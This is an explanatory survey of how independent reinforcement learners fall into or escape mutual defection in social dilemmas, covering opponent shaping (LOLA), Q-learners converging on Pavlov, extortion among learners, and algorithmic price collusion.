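# Escaping sub-optimal Nash equilibria in social dilemmas: communication and incentives among independent learners

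## Social dilemmas, Nash equilibria and independent learners

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than they could have been. Baumann (2022) gives the example of climate policy in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*. One nation's emissions make little difference, so each nation has a reason to avoid cutting its own and hope that the others cut theirs. If all of them reason this way, nobody cuts. Economists, biologists and psychologists have long studied such situations using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Machine learning researchers began studying them later. When they placed several learning programs in one environment and gave each its own score to increase, the programs often learned behavior that led to the outcome that was bad for all of them.

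The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), most accounts credit its discovery to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to make the game accessible to an audience of psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells, and each may confess or stay silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

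### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

The version below comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Cooperating means staying silent, and defecting means confessing. The first number in each cell is agent 1's reward and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

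Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S. A lone defector gets the temptation T (here 0), two cooperators each get the reward R (−1), two defectors each get the punishment P (−2), and a lone cooperator gets the "sucker" payoff S (−3). Any two-player game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Defection is better by 1 in both cases. One action strictly dominates another when it brings more reward whatever the other agents do, and defection strictly dominates cooperation here for both agents. An agent can work this out from its own rewards alone, without predicting what the other will do or assuming that the other is rational.

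A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In this game, an agent that cooperates gains 1 by switching to defection, whatever the other agent does. When both defect, either agent would lose 1 by switching to cooperation. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium.

Mutual defection is also a poor equilibrium because it is Pareto-dominated by mutual cooperation. An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another outcome is better for at least one agent and worse for none, and mutual cooperation gives both agents −1 while mutual defection gives both −2. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that is dominated. The outcomes with a lone defector are unfair, but any move away from them makes the defector worse off. Social welfare, the sum of the agents' rewards, is −4 when both defect, −3 when one cooperates and −2 when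 both do. This seems to be why Flood and Dresher cared about the game, which they thought was a counterexample to the view that a game's equilibria are its natural solutions.

### How independent learners reach the bad outcome

The agents discussed so far know their rewards in advance, but learning agents usually don't. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. It observes its situation (the "state"), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward in future. When an action has later consequences, the agent adds up its rewards over time, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An independent learner learns only from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

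Let agent 1 cooperate with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. Multiplying each of agent 1's four rewards by the probability of its cell gives agent 1's expected reward:

pq(−1) + p(1 − q)(−3) + (1 − p)q(0) + (1 − p)(1 − q)(−2) = −2 − p + 2q

Agent 1's expected reward changes at a rate of −1 as p, its probability of cooperating, rises, however often agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1 can therefore always raise its reward by cooperating less, and a learner that follows its own reward ends at p = 0. The gradient in q, agent 2's probability of cooperating, is +2, so agent 2's cooperation raises agent 1's reward by twice as much as agent 1's own cooperation lowers it. By symmetry, agent 2 also learns to stop cooperating, and the agents go from a reward of −1 each under mutual cooperation to −2 each under mutual defection.

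Policy-gradient methods follow this slope directly. The policy has adjustable parameters, and after each batch of experience the agent moves them a small step in the direction that raises its expected reward. It does not know the formula above, so it estimates the slope from samples. In the oldest method of the family, REINFORCE, the agent plays, looks at the reward that followed each action, and shifts its probabilities towards the actions that paid best. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out what such learners do on average in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs the actor c and gives the partner b. The running game is the case c = 1, b = 2, with 3 subtracted from every reward. For a single round, their equation for the probability x of cooperating becomes

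dx/dt = −2αc · x²(1 − x)²

where α is the size of the learning step. The right-hand side is negative for every x strictly between 0 and 1, so cooperation always declines. The speed varies a great deal, however. At x = 0.99 the decline is more than 600 times slower than at x = 0.5, and a pair of nearly perfect cooperators could pass for stable in a short experiment.

Russell and colleagues prove that a whole population of these learners converges to pure defection, whether the agents keep their partners or draw new ones every round. But cooperation can rise if the population starts out varied enough and agents stay with a partner only when both cooperated. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports another exception in a repeated game, where isolated pairs of selfish gradient learners converged to mutual defection but a large population whose members learned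 at different speeds did not. Neither exception applies to two learners who face only each other in a single game.

In Q-learning, the other standard method, the agent stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This number estimates the total discounted reward the agent will receive if it takes that action and acts as well as it can afterwards. When the agent takes the action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r plus γ times the highest estimate in s′. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another to explore. A single game has no next state, so the estimates are running averages of the rewards. Against a partner that cooperates with probability q, the estimates settle at −3 + 2q for cooperation and −2 + 2q for defection. The estimate for defection is higher by 1, as before, so the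 Q-learner defects.

Saying that a learner "settles" assumes that q stays constant. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. When they learn too, the environment becomes non-stationary, so the same action in the same state brings different rewards at different times. Old experience can then mislead the learner. Suppose agent 1 last tried cooperation when q was 0.9 and last tried defection when q had fallen to 0.2. Its estimates are then −1.2 for cooperation and −1.6 for defection, and for a while it will cooperate by mistake.

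Non-stationarity does not explain mutual defection here. Agent 1's gradient is −1 whatever the value of q, so even a perfect forecast of q would not help it. Agent 1 could gain by cooperating more if agent 2 responded to a rise in p by raising q. The full effect on agent 1's payoff would then be −1 + 2(dq/dp), which is positive when agent 2 matches more than half of the increase. An independent learner leaves out the second term. This is correct in a single game with simultaneous choices, because agent 2 cannot respond to a choice it has not seen.

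Language models can fall into the same trap as these two algorithms, even though they choose by reading and reasoning rather than by following a gradient in the game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave recent language models a written description of the same game (with 3 added to each reward) and of three other single-shot dilemmas, and the models defected throughout.

### A good outcome that is no equilibrium, and one that is merely risky

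With letters in place of numbers, agent 1's gradient in p is

−[q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)]

The two differences in this expression correspond to the two motives for defecting that Baumann distinguishes. T − R measures greed, the gain from defecting on a partner who cooperates. P − S measures fear, the loss avoided by defecting on a partner who defects. In the running game both equal 1, so q drops out. Both are positive in any prisoner's dilemma, so the gradient is negative for every q.

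Without greed, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. In the two-player version, R is the highest payoff and S is the lowest, with T and P in between. Hunting stag together is now a Nash equilibrium, since neither player gains by leaving a partner who stays. Hunting hare is also an equilibrium, but it is Pareto-dominated. Hunting stag is risky because an agent who does it alone gets the lowest payoff. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004) uses payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. With these payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 75 per cent likely to join.

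The gradient is positive when q is high and negative when q is low, so the equilibrium that learners reach depends on where they start. One pair may reach the good equilibrium while another pair, using the same algorithm in the same game, reaches the bad one. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends in that outcome. In the stag hunt each equilibrium has its own basin, whereas in the single prisoner's dilemma every pair of gradient learners with some chance of taking either action lies in the basin of mutual defection.

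This difference affects which remedies can work. In a stag hunt, changing what the agents expect of each other may be enough, because an agent that believes its partner will hunt stag has a selfish reason to hunt stag too. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a believable promise to cooperate can change only the agent's estimate of q, and defection yields 1 more at every q. A remedy there has to change the rewards or make future rewards depend on current choices. Experiments on cooperation among learners use both kinds of game, and success in a stag hunt is weak evidence that a remedy will work in a prisoner's dilemma.

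### More than two agents

The public goods game is the usual many-player counterpart of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of n players has one unit of money and may put any part of it into a common fund. The organiser multiplies the fund by a factor k, larger than 1 but smaller than n, and divides the result equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. Each unit contributed therefore returns k units to the group but only k/n, which is less than 1, to the contributor. Contributing nothing is the dominant action, even though everyone would be better off if all players contributed than if no one did.

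Tewolde and colleagues use an example with three players and k = 1.5, in which each player either contributes its whole unit or keeps it. Each player ends with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do. A lone free-rider gets 2, and a lone contributor gets 0.5. Contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises each of the other two players' payoffs by 0.5. The ratio of this loss to the total gain for others is one to two, as in the running game, but here the gain is split between two players, and a bargain to secure it would have to involve both.

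In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) show that, in a richer setting, adding independent learners can make all of them worse off. In their Commons Harvest environment, a simulated orchard, an agent earns 1 for every apple it picks, apples regrow faster where more of them remain, and a patch picked bare never recovers. The researchers trained independent policy-gradient learners, starting with one agent and gradually adding others up to seven. The orchard survived in all five repetitions with two to four agents but collapsed with five to seven. The larger groups stripped the patches quickly, nothing regrew, and every agent earned less. Willis and colleagues explain this as the reverse of a public goods game. The picker gets the whole value of an apple, while everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth, so each agent's share of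 the loss shrinks as the group grows. They also mention that larger groups find it harder to coordinate, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

### Repetition

Two agents who meet repeatedly can base their choices on what happened before, which creates equilibria that the single game lacks. The simplest example is a "trigger" strategy, in which an agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. If both agents follow it in the running example, each receives −1 in every round, for a total of −1/(1 − γ) at discount factor γ. An agent that defects gets 0 once and −2 in every later round, for a total of −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more, which agrees with Garrido-Merchán's general threshold of (T − R)/(T − P). More generally, a family of results known as the folk theorem shows that if the agents are patient enough, almost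 any pair of average rewards that the game can produce, and that gives each agent more than −2, can result from some equilibrium. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium. Skyrms considers only two strategies, the trigger and unconditional defection, with a 0.6 probability of another round each time. On the scale used here, two trigger players total −2.5 each and two defectors −5 each, while a defector who meets a trigger player totals −3 and the trigger player −6. Each strategy is the best reply to itself, and the trigger is the riskier of the two, so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Agents also need memory to use the new equilibria, because an agent that ignores the past cannot punish or reward the other's behaviour. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) likewise reports that defection prevails among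 learning agents when they ignore experience or become short-sighted. Even when cooperative strategies such as tit-for-tat are in equilibrium, learners may not find them.

### What a remedy has to change

In the single game, agent 1 loses 1 by cooperating and agent 2 gains 2 from it. If agent 2 pays agent 1 an amount x whenever agent 1 cooperates, agent 1's gradient becomes x − 1 and agent 2 keeps 2 − x of the benefit. Both gain from this trade when x is strictly between 1 and 2, since agent 1 has no reason to change its behaviour at exactly 1 and agent 2 has no reason to pay at exactly 2.

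If both agents make the same offer, with x = 1.5, two cooperators pay each other and still end at −1 each, while two defectors pay nothing and stay at −2. A lone cooperator now gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5, and a lone defector gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. Agent 1's expected reward becomes −2 + 0.5p + 0.5q, so following the gradient of its own reward now leads it to cooperate instead of defect. The learners need no change and still follow only their own reward.

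This arrangement depends on agent 2 paying whenever agent 1 cooperates. But once agent 1 has cooperated, paying only lowers agent 2's reward, so if agent 2 can choose separately whether to pay, it will learn not to, for the same reason that it learned not to cooperate. An offer works if something makes it binding, or if the payer can learn that its payments change what the other agent does later. Messages raise a similar difficulty, because an agent loses nothing by promising to cooperate or, in a single game, by breaking that promise.

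Researchers have tried several ways to help independent learners escape sub-optimal equilibria. Some let agents exchange messages, either as cheap talk, which is non-binding and doesn't change the payoffs, or as promises in ordinary language. Others let agents give gifts, which are unconditional side payments made as ordinary actions, or learn incentive functions, which set how much reward one agent gives another for each action it observes. Others use binding agreements, either through contracts that transfer reward according to what each agent does or through mediators that act for the agents under a published plan. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) instead redesigns the agents, adding a term for other agents' outcomes to each learner's objective.

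## Learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, without messages or payments

Patient agents can sustain cooperation in equilibrium when the game is repeated, but permanent defection is also an equilibrium. To judge whether messages or payments help, we therefore need to know which of these equilibria learners reach without them.

### Naive gradient learners

In an early study from 2017, Foerster and colleagues had pairs of learners play the running game repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.96, far above the 1/2 needed for a trigger strategy to sustain cooperation. Each agent remembered one round, so its policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With policies this small, the researchers could calculate each agent's expected total reward exactly and let the agents follow the true gradient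 instead of a noisy estimate. Over 50 training runs, "naive" learners, which follow only the gradient of their own reward, came to defect in every situation. They averaged a reward of −1.98 per round, and learners that estimated the gradient from samples did no better.

A simplified version of the game shows why memory alone did not help. Let agent 1 cooperate with probability u after agent 2 has cooperated and with probability v after agent 2 has defected. Let agent 2 ignore the past and cooperate with probability q in every round. Over many rounds, agent 1 cooperates with probability qu + (1 − q)v, and the average rewards per round are

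agent 1: −2 − [qu + (1 − q)v] + 2q

agent 2: −2 − q + 2[qu + (1 − q)v]

Agent 2's reward changes with q at a rate of −1 + 2(u − v). Agent 2 learns to cooperate only if u exceeds v by more than 1/2, so agent 1 must already reciprocate strongly. If u and v start as random numbers between 0 and 1, that happens one time in eight. Agent 1 also has no incentive to reciprocate. Its reward changes with u at a rate of −q and with v at a rate of −(1 − q), because cooperating costs it 1 and doesn't change agent 2's q. Agent 1 therefore follows its gradient and lowers both u and v to zero, and agent 2 then has nothing to gain from cooperating.

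### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

Agent 1 wrongly treats q as fixed, when agent 2 is also learning. Foerster and colleagues corrected this with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). By their account, it was the first method for what researchers now call opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its own behaviour changes what the other agent will learn.

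Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' policy parameters, V₁ and V₂ for their expected total rewards, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ for gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. A naive learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner increases the reward it would get after the other agent has taken one naive learning step, Δθ₂:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁, where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

Here η is the size of the step that the LOLA learner expects the other agent to take. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the change that the LOLA learner makes to its own parameters:

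δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the naive gradient, multiplied by the learner's own step size δ. The second term has two factors. ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. Together they push agent 1 towards policies that teach agent 2 to do what benefits agent 1. (The method leaves out one further term, which comes from the fact that ∇₂V₁ itself depends on θ₁.)

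In the single game the second term is zero, because agent 2's gradient in q is −1 whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 cannot influence what agent 2 learns, so LOLA behaves exactly like naive learning. In the simplified repeated game, agent 2's gradient is −1 + 2(u − v), which agent 1 can change. Suppose u, v and q all start at 1/2. The naive gradients in u and v are both −0.5. Agent 1 gains 2 per unit increase in q, so the LOLA term adds 4η to the gradient in u and subtracts 4η from the gradient in v. With η = 0.25 the totals are +0.5 and −1.5. Agent 1 therefore learns to return cooperation and punish defection, and once u − v exceeds 1/2, even a naive partner starts learning to cooperate.

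The strategy that emerges is close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged a reward of −1.06 per round with exact gradients and −1.17 with estimated ones. Foerster and colleagues put the probability that these agents played tit-for-tat at 81 and 66 per cent, respectively. They report about 20 per cent for naive learners. A likely reason is that a pair of constant defectors makes the same moves as a tit-for-tat pair in one of the five situations, the one that follows mutual defection. The figure cannot mean that a fifth of the naive pairs cooperated, because that would have raised their average reward to about −1.8.

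A selfish agent would also choose LOLA over naive learning, because LOLA scores higher against either kind of partner. When Foerster and colleagues compared the two rules, a LOLA learner got −1.28 against a naive partner, while a naive learner got −1.99. Against a LOLA partner, a LOLA learner got −1.04 and a naive learner got −1.54. They also tested a learner that models its partner as a LOLA learner, which takes the lookahead one step further. Against a LOLA partner it got −1.17, less than plain LOLA did.

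LOLA needs to know the other agent's rewards and, in its basic form, the other agent's policy parameters, neither of which an independent learner has. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with and without access to the parameters in the Coin Game. Two agents, one red and one blue, move around a grid and get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, which gives about 50 per cent of their own colour and an average of zero points. LOLA learners with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. This fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer the parameters from the other's behaviour.

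Another criticism is that LOLA predicts the opponent's step Δθ₂ as if the opponent were a naive learner. If both agents use LOLA, each predicts a step that the other does not take. In theory, then, the method works best against naive learners, but its use gives them an incentive to switch methods. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, make the same objection to a family of later methods that also differentiate through the opponent's update. Another family avoids assuming a particular learning rule by treating the opponent's learning as part of a longer game. A slow "meta-learner" plays through many of the opponent's updates and learns by ordinary reinforcement which behaviour earns the most reward over the whole period. These methods need one agent to learn quickly and the other slowly, a division of roles that Weis and colleagues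 also criticise as artificial.

### Q-learners and the Pavlov strategy

LOLA changes the learning rule to produce cooperation. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary Q-learning can also produce it under some conditions. The agent plays against a copy of itself and remembers one round. It keeps eight estimates, one for each combination of the four possible previous outcomes and the two actions.

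A policy can last under Q-learning only if it is a fixed point, meaning that its own actions have the highest values under the estimates it produces. The table shows which of five policies Bertrand and colleagues count as fixed points.

| Policy | After both defected | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the agent defected | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
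| Always defect | defect | defect | defect | defect | yes |
| Lose-shift | cooperate | defect | defect | defect | no |
| Grim trigger | defect | cooperate | defect | defect | yes |
| Pavlov | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | yes |
| Tit-for-tat | defect | cooperate | defect | cooperate | no |

Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates whenever the two agents made the same move in the last round. Pavlov and grim trigger, the trigger strategy introduced earlier, are both subgame-perfect equilibria when agents are patient enough. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, so it doesn't depend on threats that an agent would rather not carry out.

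Tit-for-tat fails this test. Suppose both agents play it in the running game and agent 2 has just defected alone. If agent 1 retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and agent 1 gets 0, −3, 0, −3, .... If agent 1 cooperates instead, both cooperate from then on and it gets −1 every round. Cooperating is better when the discount factor γ is above 1/2. Below 1/2, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is never worthwhile. A Q-learner facing tit-for-tat therefore stops playing tit-for-tat itself and switches to constant cooperation or constant defection.

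Pavlov has a stricter requirement than grim trigger because it punishes for only one round. Let r_DC, r_CC and r_DD stand for the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs T, R and P. Suppose two Pavlov players have just cooperated. If one of them defects, it gets r_DC. Their moves no longer match, so both defect in the next round and get r_DD. Now the moves match again and both return to cooperation. If the agent had kept cooperating, it would have received r_CC in both rounds, and everything from the third round on would have been the same. Cooperation is therefore better when

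r_CC + γ r_CC > r_DC + γ r_DD, that is, when γ > (r_DC − r_CC)/(r_CC − r_DD)

In the running game the ratio is (0 + 1)/(−1 + 2) = 1. The discount factor is always below 1, so agents cannot sustain Pavlov there, however patient they are. A defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in the next round, and discounting makes that loss smaller than the gain.

Bertrand and colleagues used much milder payoffs. They set the rewards with a single number g between 1 and 2, which makes the ratio (2 − g)/(2(g − 1)). They chose g = 1.8, so the ratio is 0.125, well below their discount factor of 0.6. In their game, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 0.2 and raises its partner's by 1.8, nine times as much. In the running game, the partner gains only twice what the agent loses.

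### How the Q-learner gets there

In the proof, an agent starts out always defecting and moves to Pavlov in three phases. To simplify the numbers, we subtract a constant from all rewards so that mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1.6. With γ = 0.6, the total discounted reward is then 0 for permanent defection and 1.6/0.4 = 4 for permanent cooperation.

In the first phase both players defect every round. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true value of 0, while the estimate for cooperating stays where it began because neither player ever tries it. If that estimate began above 0, the estimate for defecting eventually drops below it, and both players switch to cooperating after mutual defection, so their policy becomes lose-shift.

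Under lose-shift, the players cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so their rewards alternate between 1.6 and 0. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation moves towards 1.5, the value of this cycle. If the estimate for cooperating in that situation, which the players have not yet tried, began above 1.5, it eventually becomes the higher of the two. The players then go on cooperating and have reached Pavlov. In the last phase, the estimate for continued cooperation rises towards 4, and the players have no reason to change again.

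Whether the agent reaches Pavlov depends largely on its starting estimates. The estimated value of cooperating must start between 0 and 1.5 after mutual defection, and between 1.5 and 4 after mutual cooperation. Reinforcement learning researchers call such starting values "optimistic" because they are higher than the rewards the agent has been getting, and they lead it to try actions it would otherwise neglect. When Bertrand and colleagues broke any one of their conditions on the starting values, the agent did not reach Pavlov. A programmer can choose the starting values in a table freely, but a neural network's starting values follow from random weights. The researchers therefore first trained the network against a random player for 500 iterations, which produced a policy of constant defection. They then let the network play itself with gradually decreasing exploration, and it reached Pavlov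 after about 6,000 iterations.

A second theorem covers an agent that sometimes explores. If its learning steps and exploration rate are small enough, it reaches Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability. Both count as cooperative in the theorem, although lose-shift players cooperate only every other round. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, cooperation was most common with small steps and little exploration, and never occurred with an exploration rate of 0.2.

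The main objection is that both players choose from one shared table. Without exploration, two copies that start in the same situation always make the same move, so the rewards for lone defection and lone cooperation appear nowhere in the three phases. The agent in effect decides for both players, and anyone doing that would prefer mutual cooperation. The same three phases would therefore lead two non-exploring copies to cooperate in the running game, even though Pavlov is not an equilibrium there. With exploration, a copy that happened to defect alone would find that it gained by doing so.

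Bertrand and colleagues say the major limitation of their analysis is self-play. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which players with separate tables moved between several strategies but mostly played Pavlov. They leave for future work a proof for separate tables, which has to handle players that switch at different times.

### Separate learners that keep exploring

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed Q-learners that each have their own table. They prove that a policy is stable under learning if, in every situation, its action is strictly the best reply to the other agent's policy. Always-defect meets this condition at any discount factor γ. With little exploration, grim trigger meets it when γ > c/b and Pavlov when γ > c/(b − c), where c is the cost of cooperating and b is its benefit to the partner. In the running game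 c is 1 and b is 2, so the thresholds are 1/2 and 1, and grim trigger is the only cooperative policy left.

Grim trigger produces very little cooperation among agents that explore, however. Suppose each agent takes the action it doesn't prefer with a small probability e. The first slip by either agent ends cooperation, which resumes only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, with probability e². Both agents therefore intend to cooperate in only e/2 of all rounds. If they explore 1 per cent of the time by choosing at random between the two actions, e is 0.005 and the share is a quarter of one per cent.

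Geng and colleagues find that when agents are very patient and explore a little, grim trigger becomes unstable but Pavlov remains stable. An agent that cooperates after mutual defection loses c, but with probability e its grim-trigger partner cooperates by accident in the same round, and a long stretch of cooperation begins. For agents with a discount factor close to 1, the expected gain exceeds the loss if (1 − 2e)b > 2c, which holds at low rates of exploration when b is 5c. An agent that cooperates after mutual defection and otherwise plays grim trigger is playing Pavlov. In the running game b is exactly 2c, so the condition never holds. Grim trigger therefore remains stable, and agents that play it defect almost constantly.

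Learners that begin as defectors can abandon defection even when it is a stable policy. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, agents initially preferred defection in every situation but moved, on average over 100 runs, to Pavlov. The payoffs were b = 5 and c = 1, the discount factor was 0.999, and exploration fell gradually from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. Agents escape a stable policy by chance. They update their estimates from batches of sampled rounds, and an unrepresentative batch can shift the estimates enough to change the preferred action. Smaller batches produce larger fluctuations.

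Geng and colleagues calculate the effect for a single-shot stag hunt. Two stag hunters get 4 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hare hunter gets 2 if the partner hunts stag and 1 if the partner also hunts hare. The time learners take to leave either equilibrium grows exponentially with the batch size. The exponent is 64 times as large for the good equilibrium as for the bad one, so in the long run the learners spend most of their time hunting stag. The noise favours cooperation only because hunting stag is the better choice against a partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare. With some other payoffs, it would favour the bad equilibrium.

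Two Q-learners can cooperate even in the single game, which has no cooperative equilibrium. Geng and colleagues show this on the running matrix, with 2 added to every reward. An agent updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. While both agents prefer cooperation, their estimates for defection rise slowly, because they rarely try it but get a high reward when they do. Once defection has the higher estimate, both switch to it and get the low reward for mutual defection, so its estimate falls quickly. They now rarely update their estimates for cooperation, which stay high, so they soon prefer cooperation again. If the agents start with optimistic and identical estimates and explore 1 per cent of the time, Geng and colleagues' formula implies that they prefer cooperation about 99.5 per cent of the time. The effect vanishes once they explore more than about 29 per cent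 of the time. Geng and colleagues do not count this as a solution to the dilemma, because defection would give each agent a higher reward throughout and the agents fail to learn this.

More exploration undermines cooperation in these examples, but it can also help. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave policy-learning agents a bonus for keeping their choices random. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection ruined the environment. Both agents then earned nothing until it recovered, which had a 5 per cent chance of happening each round. With a small bonus, about half of all starting policies led to cooperation. With a medium bonus, every starting policy that gave both actions some chance led to cooperation, because the bonus stopped the agents from becoming fixed on defection. With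 larger bonuses, the agents cooperated less reliably. The result does not carry over directly to the plain repeated game, because the threat of a ruined environment gives these agents an extra reason to cooperate.

### Learning against varied partners

All the learners so far trained against one partner, usually one that learned in the same way. Weis and colleagues changed who the learners trained with. They added 2 to each reward in the running game, which makes their results easy to compare with the 2017 results for naive learners. Each game lasted 100 rounds. The learners were small recurrent neural networks that could use the whole history of the game, whereas the earlier learners remembered only one round.

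Each learner played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed opponent whose five cooperation probabilities the researchers drew at random. The learner was not told which kind of opponent it faced and had to work this out from the opponent's moves. Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, in which each agent learns only from its own reward. The other was a new method in which a network learns to predict the next moves and rewards, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and favours the actions that do well in the simulations. Learners came to cooperate with each other under both methods.

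Two control experiments ended in mutual defection. In one, the learners played only against other learners. In the other, they played the same mixture of opponents but were told at the start whom they faced. Varied opponents were therefore not enough to produce cooperation, and the learners also had to find out during the game what sort of opponent they had.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion, which here means playing in a way that makes it worthwhile for the other player to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the gains. They first trained a learner against fixed opponents only, and it learned to recognise an opponent's strategy and adjust to it within a single game. They then froze this learner and trained a new one against it. The new learner learned to steer the frozen one's adjustments and push it into cooperating on unfair terms. With A2C, the extorting agent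 received about 1.25 per round (−0.75 on the scale of the running game), which is more than mutual cooperation would give. With the predictive method, it received about 0.9. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

An agent that adjusts within a game thus corresponds to the naive learner in the LOLA experiments, and the slow changes to the network's weights correspond to the learner that shapes it. The method doesn't need a built-in assumption about how the opponent learns. An agent that knows from the start that it faces another learner doesn't need to adjust during the game, so the other agent has no adjustments to shape.

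The result is the strongest evidence here that independent learning can lead to cooperation with payoffs as harsh as those of the running game. It still depends on the designer including random opponents in the training mixture. It is also less reliable for the standard method than for the new one. When Weis and colleagues trained two extorting A2C agents against each other, they first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. The experiments cover only two-player games with two actions.

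### When the learners are sellers

Cooperation between players can harm people outside the game, such as the prosecutor in the prisoners' case or the customers of two competing sellers. If two shops both keep their prices high instead of undercutting each other, both earn more than they would in competition. Economists call this collusion. The sum of the sellers' rewards goes up, but that sum leaves out the buyers, who pay for the increase.

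The concern is practical because many sellers already let software set their prices. Bertrand and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers did so by 2015. They also describe simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learning programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts, without being told to collude. They cite work by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing software spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted it. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned to avoid competing with each other, although it does not show how they did it.

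Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, ask which equilibrium learners reach when a game has many. Unlike the learners above, each of theirs holds an explicit belief about how the others play. A learner chooses a nearly best response to its belief, plays for a while, and sometimes tests the belief against what it has observed. If the belief fails the test, the learner draws a new one at random. If it passes, the learner usually keeps it but occasionally draws a new one anyway, with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number and f(V) rises with the reward V that the learner expects. With ξ = 0.01, a learner replaces a belief that has passed the test 1 per cent of the time if f(V) is 1, and 0.01 per cent of the time if f(V) is 2.

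Dissatisfied learners therefore experiment far more than satisfied ones, and the least satisfied learner is the most likely to disrupt current play. Wang and Wu prove that if all players use the same f, then as experiments and testing errors become rare, the learners spend almost all their time near equilibria that maximise the worst-off player's payoff. In the repeated running game, such a rule would favour mutual cooperation at −1 each over mutual defection at −2 each, provided the agents are patient enough and remember enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

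The result applies to repeated Cournot competition, a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce in each period. With suitable learning settings, every long-run outcome gives every firm more profit than ordinary competition would, provided the firms are patient enough, remember enough of the past and can observe the market accurately enough. Among identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. The theorem holds in the limit as experiments become extremely rare, so it gives no estimate of how soon collusion would appear. It also depends on a rule that ties experimenting to satisfaction, which the Q-learners above do not use.

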